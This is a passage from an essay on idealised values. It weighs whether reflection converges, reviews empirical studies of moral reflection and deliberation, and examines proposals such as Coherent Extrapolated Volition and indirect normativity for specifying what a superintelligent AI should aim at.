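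Unanimity has the opposite weakness, because a single dissenter can undo most of the ranking. Suppose Greenie's ideal selves also include an eco-terrorist who ranks the careers *D* > *A* > *B* > *C*. All four selves now agree only that *A* is better than *C*. Whether the ranking rules out sabotage therefore depends on whether the procedure admits the eco-terrorist as an ideal self.

We could require only three quarters of the selves to agree. That would restore *A* > *B* > *C* > *D* for these four selves. But if their rankings were instead *A* > *B* > *C* > *D*, *B* > *C* > *D* > *A*, *C* > *D* > *A* > *B* and *D* > *A* > *B* > *C*, three quarters would prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, *C* to *D* and *D* to *A*. Greenie would then have the same kind of circular preferences that cost Lonnie three booking fees.

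Partial rankings may still help people avoid serious mistakes. Hardly any plausible idealised version of Nora would want her to spend her life eating bricks or torturing cats, even if these versions disagreed about nearly everything else. They might also agree that any of their plans would be better than what she would do without further reflection. She would then have a reason to reflect, or to follow one of the plans, before she knew which was best. But this wouldn't help much if she needed to decide how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now, and her idealised versions disagreed about that.

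### Acting as if reflection will converge

Suppose Nora doesn't know whether the acceptable ways of reflecting would all lead her to the same values. According to one argument, she should act as if they would. If they do, she could miss something important by sticking to her present convictions. If they don't, the possible results are all equally acceptable, so she loses nothing by following one of them.

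The second half of this argument leaves out what someone with firm convictions risks by deferring to the result of reflection. If Nora has organised her life around reducing animals' suffering, and reflection doesn't converge, she could give this up for the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure. A convergent result would appeal to her because she would find its principles compelling after reflecting as well as she could. But she may already find her convictions about animals compelling in that way.

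We can write this as a choice under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that reflection converges, *G* what Nora would gain by deferring if it does, and *L* what she would lose by deferring if it doesn't. Deferring is better on average if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If *L* is zero, as the original argument assumes, any chance of convergence is enough. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, convergence has to be more likely than not. If the loss is three times as large as the gain, the probability of convergence has to be above three quarters.

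Nora can give different answers for different values. She might have firm views about cruelty and hardly any about whether it is good to create more happy people. *L* would then be large for the first question and close to zero for the second, so she could keep her view about cruelty and defer to reflection on population. But people can be very confident without having thought carefully. The cult member who reads only his leader's speeches would say, correctly by his present standards, that he has an enormous amount to lose.

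*G* may also be smaller than the argument suggests, because versions of Nora could converge for bad reasons. Suppose every path of reflection eventually leads her into the machine that produces intense bliss, and she always comes out thinking that nothing else matters. Her idealised selves would agree, but only because the machine affects them all in the same way. We trust witnesses who agree more if they saw the event separately than if they rehearsed their story together, and Nora would likewise want to know why her idealised selves agree before deferring to them.

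## What happens when people reflect: the evidence

Nora can't ask her idealised selves whether they agree, because they don't exist. But researchers can study ordinary people who have thought a little longer, learned a little more, or talked to people they disagree with. They can test whether this modest reflection makes people's judgements more stable, brings their views closer together, or frees them from influences they would themselves call irrelevant.

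These results are only indirect evidence about idealised values, because an influence that survives a weekend of thought might not survive a thousand years of it. But people who expect idealised values to converge often extrapolate from what reflection already does, as Smith did when he expected better critical thinking to make moral views more alike. If small amounts of reflection don't make moral views more alike, we have less reason to expect that large amounts would.

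### The same two cases in a different order

Professional philosophers ought to be a favourable test of reflection, since they spend years practising it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases and varied which case came first. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as it changed those of the other two groups.

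Perhaps the philosophers answered too quickly, or few of them were experts on those cases. A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both explanations. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each participant read two cases like Thomson's. One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

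Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case. They were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as medium-sized. Ratings of Push and Drop moved less, by 0.18 and 0.31. As a result, 24 per cent of participants who saw Switch first rated it the same as Push, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw Push first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent.

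Neither philosophical training nor the instructions to reflect detectably reduced the effect of order on people's judgements, although the study was large enough that it would probably have picked up even a small reduction. The instructions did change the judgements themselves, as only 39 per cent of those who received them gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others.

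Philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases were no less influenced by the order of the cases, nor were those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the cases equally rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second. Among other philosophers it rose only from 42 to 52 per cent, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

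Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of 800 people from a disease and a gamble with a one in four chance of saving them all. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but 32 per cent did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

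These responses may be more reasonable than they look. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the suggestion that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. But this would not explain why participants' answers to the second problem they saw moved toward their answers to the first, since the wording should have had the same effect in either position.

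The order effect could also come from reasonable thinking. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. Someone who starts by approving of flipping the switch could approve of pushing for the same reason, but most people don't. By the end, both groups have considered the same two cases but disagree about how the cases compare, which is a small example of path dependence.

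Defenders of reflection can fairly reply that a minute and a half isn't long enough to reach reflective equilibrium. This reply is weaker for the 77 per cent of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the principle it usually illustrates, since many of them had presumably thought about it before. Still, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their result surprising and remain inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from order effects. They wouldn't expect Thomson to change her mind about her own cases because of the order in which she read them.

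The evidence is mixed on whether the order of cases affects which general principles philosophers endorse. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed this doctrine when the cases came in one order and 46 per cent when they came in another. In the later study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, not a detectable difference. If principles are steadier than verdicts about cases, a procedure that uses both might be less sensitive to order than the verdicts alone suggest.

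### Years of professional reflection

If longer reflection led people to agree, we might expect professional philosophers to agree about the main questions of ethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey sent to 7,685 philosophers in late 2020, with 1,785 complete responses (23 per cent).

Respondents could endorse more than one answer. On normative ethics, 37 per cent accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Thirty-two per cent favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and limits on what we may do to people, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents agreed more on metaethics, where 62 per cent favoured moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. Many philosophers therefore think there are moral facts but disagree about what the most general ones are.

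Philosophers agree more about some particular choices. In the survey's version of Switch, 63 per cent said one ought to divert the trolley and 13 per cent said one ought not to. Asked about an "experience machine" that could give them a wonderful simulated life, 13 per cent would enter and 77 per cent would refuse. But they divide almost evenly over eating meat, a practical question they face every day, with 48 per cent thinking it is permissible in ordinary circumstances and about 45 per cent thinking it isn't.

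Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. They defined the "swing" toward an answer as the change in its support minus the average change across all answers to the same question. Most swings were below two percentage points, which they take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. The largest swing, 5.9 points, was toward not diverting the trolley. Since that question has two main answers, the gap between them narrowed by nearly 12 points. There was also a swing of 4.4 points toward virtue ethics and 4.0 points away from consequentialism.

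A swing is a net figure, however. If fifty consequentialists had become deontologists and fifty deontologists had become consequentialists, the swing would be zero. Small swings show that the group's views were stable, but not how many individuals changed their minds.

This persistent disagreement has several possible explanations. Philosophers may not have reflected enough, especially if they specialise in logic or the history of philosophy and seldom think about ethics. They may have started from different judgements and reached different equilibria, as often happened in Freivogel's simulations. Or they may find it hard to abandon a theory they have defended in print for years. The survey can't show which of these explanations is right, because it has no comparison group of similar people who didn't become philosophers.

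For the same reason, we can't take the majority of philosophers who accept moral realism as evidence of where reflection leads. Realists may be more likely to take up philosophy, or students may pick up the view from their teachers. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't offer their results as a guide to it.

### A weekend of discussion

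Researchers can study what reflection changes by surveying people before and after it and comparing them with a control group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of this kind, America in One Room. The project brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions without taking part.

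The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, because most Democrats and most Republicans who took a position were on opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party gave the most extreme rating on their party's side.

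The averages for four of these proposals show how much the results varied:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Continue protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Require zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses | 6.90, 6.09 | 3.25, 3.15 | 3.66, 2.94 |
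| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10, 7.94 | 3.50, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the control group's views changed very little. Democrats also became more favourable to refugees, but the gap between the parties narrowed because Republicans moved further. On vehicle emissions, most of the change was among Democrats.

Reports of the overall result differ. Stanford News (2021), summarising an earlier conference paper, says that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, 19 of them significantly. In Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the organisers claim significant depolarisation on all 26. The published party averages don't support the stronger claim, since the gap widened slightly on at least three proposals, including the Green New Deal. People who started at the ends of the scale moved a long way,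 but they could move only inward, so part of that change might have happened without any discussion.

The project's design makes simple conformity less likely. Participants never voted as a group or had to reach a joint decision, and they gave their final ratings in confidential questionnaires. More than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Experts with opposing views also checked the briefing materials for balance.

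A confidential questionnaire removes the pressure to appear to agree, but a Republican who spent three days with the same small group might still have softened his views because he came to like a Democrat in it. Whether this is a distortion depends on which idealising conditions we accept. According to Stanford News, attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally. Someone who thinks reflection should include empathy will see this as an improvement, while Victor might say the weekend had merely made people sentimental.

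Discussion also seems to change opinions more than reading does. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier projects of this kind separated the two, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is a small problem for theories that idealise people only by informing them. But a briefing booklet falls far short of full and vivid information, and the discussions may have helped people take in facts they would otherwise have skimmed.

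It is harder to say whether anyone's *values* changed, because the questions were only about policies. A Republican who used to want fewer refugees might have learned that refugees commit less crime than he thought, and still care about safety as much as before.

The evidence on whether the changes lasted is also mixed. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote. The organisers say participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held after the event. But PolicyEd's teaching page on the project (2022) includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". According to the page, taking part made people more moderate in the short run and more involved in civil society in the long run.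 A weekend event can therefore have long-term effects on behaviour even if the opinions people formed there don't last.

### Judging which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues asked people about values directly. After chatbot interviews, their 500 participants judged whether some values were wiser than others. The participants were representative of the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes.

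Each participant chose one of three hypothetical questions to a chatbot, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An automated interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing lay behind it, or about a time when the participant had acted on it. The interviewer turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing, and left out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card, including one who started with "Abortion is murder".

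GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point.

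When researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The ratings are high for a process that dealt with abortion, and they suggest people can accept a result in which others judge a different value wiser than theirs.

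The meaning of "wiser" is less clear. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another for a person in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. This might be because the first clarifies what was really important about the second, or balances the second adequately against other values. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

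This definition avoids naming a supreme principle, but "really important" and "adequately" are evaluative terms that each participant had to apply for herself. Participants may not have used the definition at all. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the stories to suggest this kind of improvement, but they acknowledge that people may still have understood "wiser" differently.

The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. GPT-4 first picked out values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, then explained what the change had clarified. Readers may agree that a person has grown because the account of that growth is fluent. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the method and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A useful test would be to write an equally fluent story about the opposite change and see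 whether a majority approved of that too.

The near absence of cycles is encouraging, but a cycle can appear only where several comparisons link up, and 100 arrows can connect fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values. In about 4 per cent of cases, the researchers found a conflict they couldn't resolve and left it out. It is hard to know how many more conflicts they would have found if participants had compared values that GPT-4 didn't consider versions of each other, such as Nora's concern for everyone and Victor's loyalty to his compatriots.

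In 60 interviews, a woman mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value that came up most often in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more participants contributed. The ranking gives a value extra credit for beating values that have themselves beaten others. When the researchers simply counted votes, its position fell slightly. They see this as some evidence that the process can identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. It may do so, but the rise only counts as a success if we already believe that these women understood the question better than most people. That belief is plausible, but it is still a judgement about whose values deserve more weight.

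### Telling progress from change

Even if reflection changes what people value, and the change lasts, we would still need a way to tell whether it was progress. Someone who believes in values that are independent of people's attitudes can say that progress means getting closer to those values, but an idealising subjectivist needs a different account.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher defends an account of progress that doesn't rely on a separate realm of values or reasons. On his view, people make progress when they overcome a shortcoming in how they judge and live. They must be justified in making the change, and it must stay justified however long they go on reappraising it. They get their standards of justification from experience, by looking at which ways of revising their values seem to have worked and which have failed, and working out rules for revising them better. Those rules may lead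 them to new values, which may in turn lead them to revise the rules.

On this account, it isn't enough to find that a change has lasted or disappeared. A return to their old views by the voters who went to Dallas counts against the new views if the voters thought again and found them mistaken, but not if they simply forgot the arguments and went home to friends who had never heard them. Researchers can't tell which happened from a survey that records only opinions. They would also have to ask whether the participants remembered the arguments that had moved them, and what they now thought was wrong with those arguments.

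But standards that develop along with people's values can also protect those values. Victor's country might reappraise its nationalism for centuries, using rules its citizens learned from one another, and find it justified every time. Kitcher could reply that a reappraisal is worth little if it never takes account of the people the nationalism harms. That seems right to most of us, but Victor's compatriots would need to accept that requirement too, and their present rules may give them no reason to.

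## Specifying idealised values for humanity as a whole

Victor's compatriots can keep justifying their nationalism to one another partly because no foreigners take part in their reflection. One remedy would be to idealise everyone's values, foreigners' included, and look for what the results have in common. Unlike a theory of one person's good, this approach has to explain how to get from many idealised people to a single answer.

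Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known attempt in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is about what goal programmers should give a machine much more intelligent than they are. He thought that any list of moral principles they wrote would leave out much of what people care about, and that people might regret its mistakes forever. He proposed that the machine instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. This was only a starting procedure, which humanity's improved wishes could replace.

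Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person wants, which can differ from what they choose. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so his volition is for box B even though he chose box A. An extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want after specified growth in knowledge, thought and character, so it depends heavily on how that growth is defined.

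### Knowing more, thinking faster and growing up together

Yudkowsky's first clause, that we *knew more*, would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes and Lonnie's about the milk. But it doesn't specify which truths people learn first or how vividly they learn them. With billions of people, that includes choosing whose circumstances everyone studies. If humanity began with detailed knowledge of famines, it might develop different priorities than if it began with detailed knowledge of religious persecution.

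The second clause is that we *thought faster*. Suppose Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky lets this clause cover thinking smarter as well, for example with more neurons, and admits that this is arbitrary. Someone has to decide how far to extend Fred's thinking, because he would still be recognisable after a week of thought but perhaps not with a brain the size of a galaxy.

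Yudkowsky introduces a measure called distance to track this. A volition is at a short distance if Fred would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at a medium distance if he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance if he would find it completely incomprehensible.

The third clause is that we *were more the people we wished we were*. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to stop hating people one day. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

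This clause takes its virtues from Fred himself instead of naming any. But it ranks Fred's wish about his character above his hatred, and Smith argued that philosophers who derive reasons from desires have no rationale for such a ranking. The clause also helps only if people's ideals are better than their impulses. Suppose Victor sometimes pities drowning foreigners and wishes he were tougher. If he became more like the person he wishes he were, he would lose the pity.

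The fourth clause is that we *had grown up farther together*. People influence one another, so a forecast of what each would think alone would miss much of how they develop. Yudkowsky also wants the forecast to include the social forces that make people nicer, and thinks it might leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

This clause probably leaves the largest choice unstated. Someone has to decide who meets whom, on what terms, and which kinds of influence count. The organisers of the weekend in Dallas had to make many such decisions even for three days of discussion among 523 people. Selecting influences because they make people nicer also assumes that niceness is good.

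Yudkowsky adds that we should extrapolate and interpret our wishes the way we would wish to. He avoids circularity by doing this in steps. We would need a definition of wisdom before we could ask how a wiser Fred would define it, so we first ask how Fred would define it if he knew more and thought faster. We then use his answer to describe a wiser Fred, ask him again, and so on.

This is better than accepting any procedure that approves of itself, which would allow the pill that makes Nora care only about paperclips. Each step has to start from the person as she was before it. But the first step still comes from the programmers, and Yudkowsky accepts that different first steps may lead to different results, each best by its own standard, as long as all of them are nice places to live. That is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which places are nice.

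Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary in an online reference work, describes a simpler version. The target is what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or more ability to change themselves. This version doesn't require people to grow up together, and it replaces their ideals with self-knowledge and self-control. These conditions are more neutral, but they leave more undecided. For example, Victor could use perfect self-control to overcome either his prejudice or his pity.

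### Acting only where wishes cohere

Yudkowsky wants the machine to act only where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and the rest don't strongly disagree. A person's wish counts for less if her extrapolation could easily have gone another way, which he calls spread, or if she contradicts herself, which he calls muddle. An example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't get one.

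In his example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight and muddled one held by 60 per cent, so the majority wouldn't always win. If we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, each person in the smaller group would have to count for more than six times as much as each person in the larger one. The machine would therefore need a way to compare how strongly different people want things.

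Yudkowsky sets a higher standard for making things happen than for preventing them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The caution is sensible, but it isn't always clear which standard applies. Ending a famine, for example, both prevents deaths and steers the world toward one particular future.

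Where wishes don't cohere, the machine should hold back. If humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the machine should leave their options open. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely, but never guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he would let programmers try only a few plausible definitions of "want" before giving up.

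When people's extrapolated values conflict, it is safer for a machine to do nothing than to invent an agreement, much as a partial ranking of Greenie's careers is safer than a forced complete one. But doing nothing still favours those who want things to stay as they are. If Nora's extrapolated self wants to abolish factory farms and Victor's wants to keep them, a machine that does nothing because they disagree gives Victor what he wants.

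Yudkowsky came to doubt parts of his rule while writing the essay. If every change needed broad agreement, it might be too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. So he decided that the rules about coherence belonged mainly to a world people might later choose to live in, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they didn't make it harder to improve.

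He also gives a reason to expect some coherence. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. People who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, want the same thing, so their wishes add up. This argument doesn't work if most of the world dislikes the same small minority, because those wishes add up too.

Coherence may require less agreement than it seems to. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. With enough resources, a goal can suit everyone without resolving all their disagreements. A second bottle of water would end the conflict between Lonnie and Tad. But resources help mainly when people's wishes concern their own share. Nora wants no one anywhere to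 leave foreigners to drown, so giving her and Victor separate countries wouldn't satisfy her.

### A majority that agrees on something terrible

Suppose only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The selfish majority wouldn't agree to anything that harmed them, but they might agree to let anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. They might also vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from later decisions. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

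Yudkowsky rejects the obvious remedy of starting with a list of rights that no majority can remove, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He also wouldn't want al-Qaeda programmers to write their own convictions into a machine. He argues that if such programmers sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, we would tell them not to trust their present views and to include everyone, and that we should follow the same advice.

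This is a good argument against building in one's own moral opinions. Like the double-blind ice-cream test, it supports rules that people could accept before knowing whom the rules will help. It is a weaker argument for these particular clauses. Yudkowsky imagines that the terrorists would want the machine to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam, and someone with other convictions might want it to stop earlier.

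His safeguard is an off switch. The programmers may refuse to start the machine, and they may need to appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the first attempt fails, he would allow them two more. Choosing among three outcomes would give them at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the future. That is very little compared with writing the outcome themselves, but the judge would still be using her own values if she rejected, for example, a future full of torture.

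Yudkowsky also claims less for his result than Firth or Smith did for theirs. He thinks humanity's extrapolated volition would have no moral authority, and that people who disagreed with it would not be obliged to change their minds. He expects people to want it mainly for emergency help, after which they would make their own decisions. A critic therefore can't refute the proposal just by showing that humanity's extrapolated volition could be wrong. But someone who has to live with what the machine does might reasonably want a better justification.

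### Extrapolating people separately, together or through one person

In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author point out that working out humanity's extrapolated volition may require at least partly working out each individual's. The difficulties of comparing lives would then recur for every person, and billions of parliaments of possible selves would be needed instead of one.

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later paper on Yudkowsky's proposal, recommends that designers build a system to discover what goals we would want it to have on reflection, rather than program a moral theory into it. In one variant, which crazy88 quotes, the system extrapolates each person separately by correcting their factual mistakes and giving them time to reflect. The extrapolated people then negotiate a combined utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

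The alternative is to extrapolate people together, as Yudkowsky's fourth clause requires, so that they influence each other before their values settle. This might bring them closer to agreement, as talking did in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's later simulations. But a minority might also give in after centuries of social pressure. Separate extrapolation protects the minority from that pressure, but Victor would then finish reflecting before he had to answer any foreigners.

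With negotiation, the designer doesn't have to list any values, since people bring their own. Each person can decide whether to accept a deal by comparing it with what she would get without one. The outcome therefore depends on what happens if the talks fail. If everyone would then get nothing, they all have a strong reason to compromise, but if the world would stay as it is, people who are doing well can hold out for more.

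Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposes something much more precise. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing how to find it. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains the proposal, we would:

1. make a mathematical model of one human brain;
2. specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good;
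3. define *U* as whatever utility function it comes up with.

An AI would then try to maximise *U*. *U* is defined even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is defined even though we can't count them. The hope is that a powerful AI could estimate what the brain would conclude. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a world as how good the author would judge it after idealised reflection.

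Christiano claims only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't think it is an adequate way to control an AI.

The definition contains no list of values, but someone has to choose the brain and its surroundings. If the brain is Victor's, several centuries of thought may only make his nationalism more systematic. He may go mad without company, so someone may have to choose companions for him. Asking for a utility function also favours people who think in terms of better and worse outcomes over people who think they must keep promises whatever the outcome. The person in the simulation would still have to decide how to weigh other people's interests against his own.

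*extrapolating values without outsourcing*, an online criticism, objects that Christiano has formalised how to safely hand the problem to simulated people but hasn't explained how extrapolation works. It recommends using neuroscience to find the procedure humans actually use to make decisions, then idealising that procedure by its own criteria. That would tell us more about extrapolation, but researchers would first have to decide which parts of the brain's activity count as criteria and which count as mistakes.

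In a comment on the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky explains why he wants a procedure. Telling a chess program to make good moves gives it nothing to calculate. We have to define a good move by something the program can check, such as whether the move leads to a position that is a win under the rules. In chess, however, everyone already agrees on what counts as winning.

### Three choices designers can't avoid

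Seth Baum (2020) argues that proposals of this kind have a weak ethical basis, because society has no single aggregate view for an AI to find. He treats them as social choice, in which a group's decision is derived from its members' views. Their designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

Yudkowsky starts by extrapolating the values of the people alive today and lets them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He doesn't want to extrapolate infants in isolation, because a six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that points toward becoming an adult. He would rather let humanity as a whole decide what infants, or people with Alzheimer's disease, should become.

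Starting with a small group and letting it expand can give a different result from starting with a large one. Suppose 45 out of 100 people want to give 30 chimpanzees a vote, which would also be in the chimpanzees' interests. If only the people vote, the proposal loses by 55 to 45. If the chimpanzees already have a vote, it wins by 75 to 55. Each group of voters would approve of its own membership, so neither vote shows who should have been included.

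To measure people's values, the designers could record what people choose, ask them what they think or try to detect what they feel. Nora's choices would count as support for cake, but her considered judgement would count as support for salad. The designers must then choose an idealisation procedure, including how much information, calm and empathy to assume, because humanity might hold different views if it were better informed.

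Even with one clear set of idealised values for each person, the designers need a rule for aggregating them. They could ask the AI to find the best rule, but it would need some standard for "best". If it asked people which rule they preferred, it would need a rule for combining their answers too. Yudkowsky concedes the general point that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

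People could also influence the result by manipulating any of these choices. Baum notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that they could even try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. Idealisation might undo the effects of propaganda, but it can't restore the views of people who were killed or never born. Baum thinks we need ethics to tell good manipulation from bad, and governance to act on that judgement. An AI's designers therefore can't get all their ethics from the aggregate.

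### Two people and four options

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common answer to the question of aggregation, which is that an AI with many people to serve should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. To do this, it has to put their preferences on a common scale. Suppose two fully idealised people value four options as follows:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal standard deviations |
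|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.35** |
| Y | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 2.12 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers show how each person compares the options. Person 1, for example, would be indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of X and a 95 per cent chance of Z. Multiplying all her numbers by ten wouldn't change her preferences, but it would let them determine how the totals rank the options. We therefore need a rule for scaling each person's numbers before we add them.

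One rule scales each person's numbers so that the gap between their best and worst options is the same for everyone. Both gaps are already 1, so we can add the numbers as they are. Y wins by 1.05 to 1.00.

Another rule gives everyone the same standard deviation by dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from their average. Person 1's values have an average of 0.2625 and a standard deviation of about 0.426. Person 2's have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After the division, X has a total of 1/0.426, or about 2.35, and Y has a total of 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5, or about 2.12, so X wins.

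Person 1 cares about hardly anything except X, so her values vary less overall than person 2's. The second rule compensates by giving her about 17 per cent more weight, which is more than the roughly 5 per cent needed for X to win.

Each rule applies the same formula to both people, so its supporters can say it treats them equally. But supporters of different rules mean different things by equality, and more information about X or Y would not show which supporters are right, because both people are already fully informed.

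The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. If we remove W, which neither person prefers to anything else, the second rule switches to Y, by 2.23 to 2.17. If we keep W and add a fifth option, V, which person 1 values at 0 and person 2 at −1, the first rule switches to X. Person 2's range is now 2, so we halve the differences between her values, and X beats Y by 1.50 to 1.05. For humanity as a whole, the options might be all possible futures, and it is hard to say which to include.

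Negotiation does not require a common scale, but someone must still choose the fallback, which is what people get if they do not agree. That choice largely determines the result. If the fallback is W, the two people might toss a coin between X and Y, which would give person 1 an average of 0.525 and person 2 an average of 0.5. If it is Z, person 2 already has as much as she can get, so person 1 can hope only for Y. If it is X, person 1 has no reason to accept anything else.

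In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views can't replace combining moral considerations, and only moves that task elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. Their conclusion fits this example, where the seemingly technical choice between ranges and standard deviations decides whose favourite option wins.

### Three recent alternatives

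Since designers have to make evaluative choices anyway, some researchers would rather give up the search for what everyone would want. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) say they think societies work despite disagreements that nobody can argue away, because people have ways of resolving conflicts. They reject the idea that a society shares a deep, perhaps hidden, objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding.

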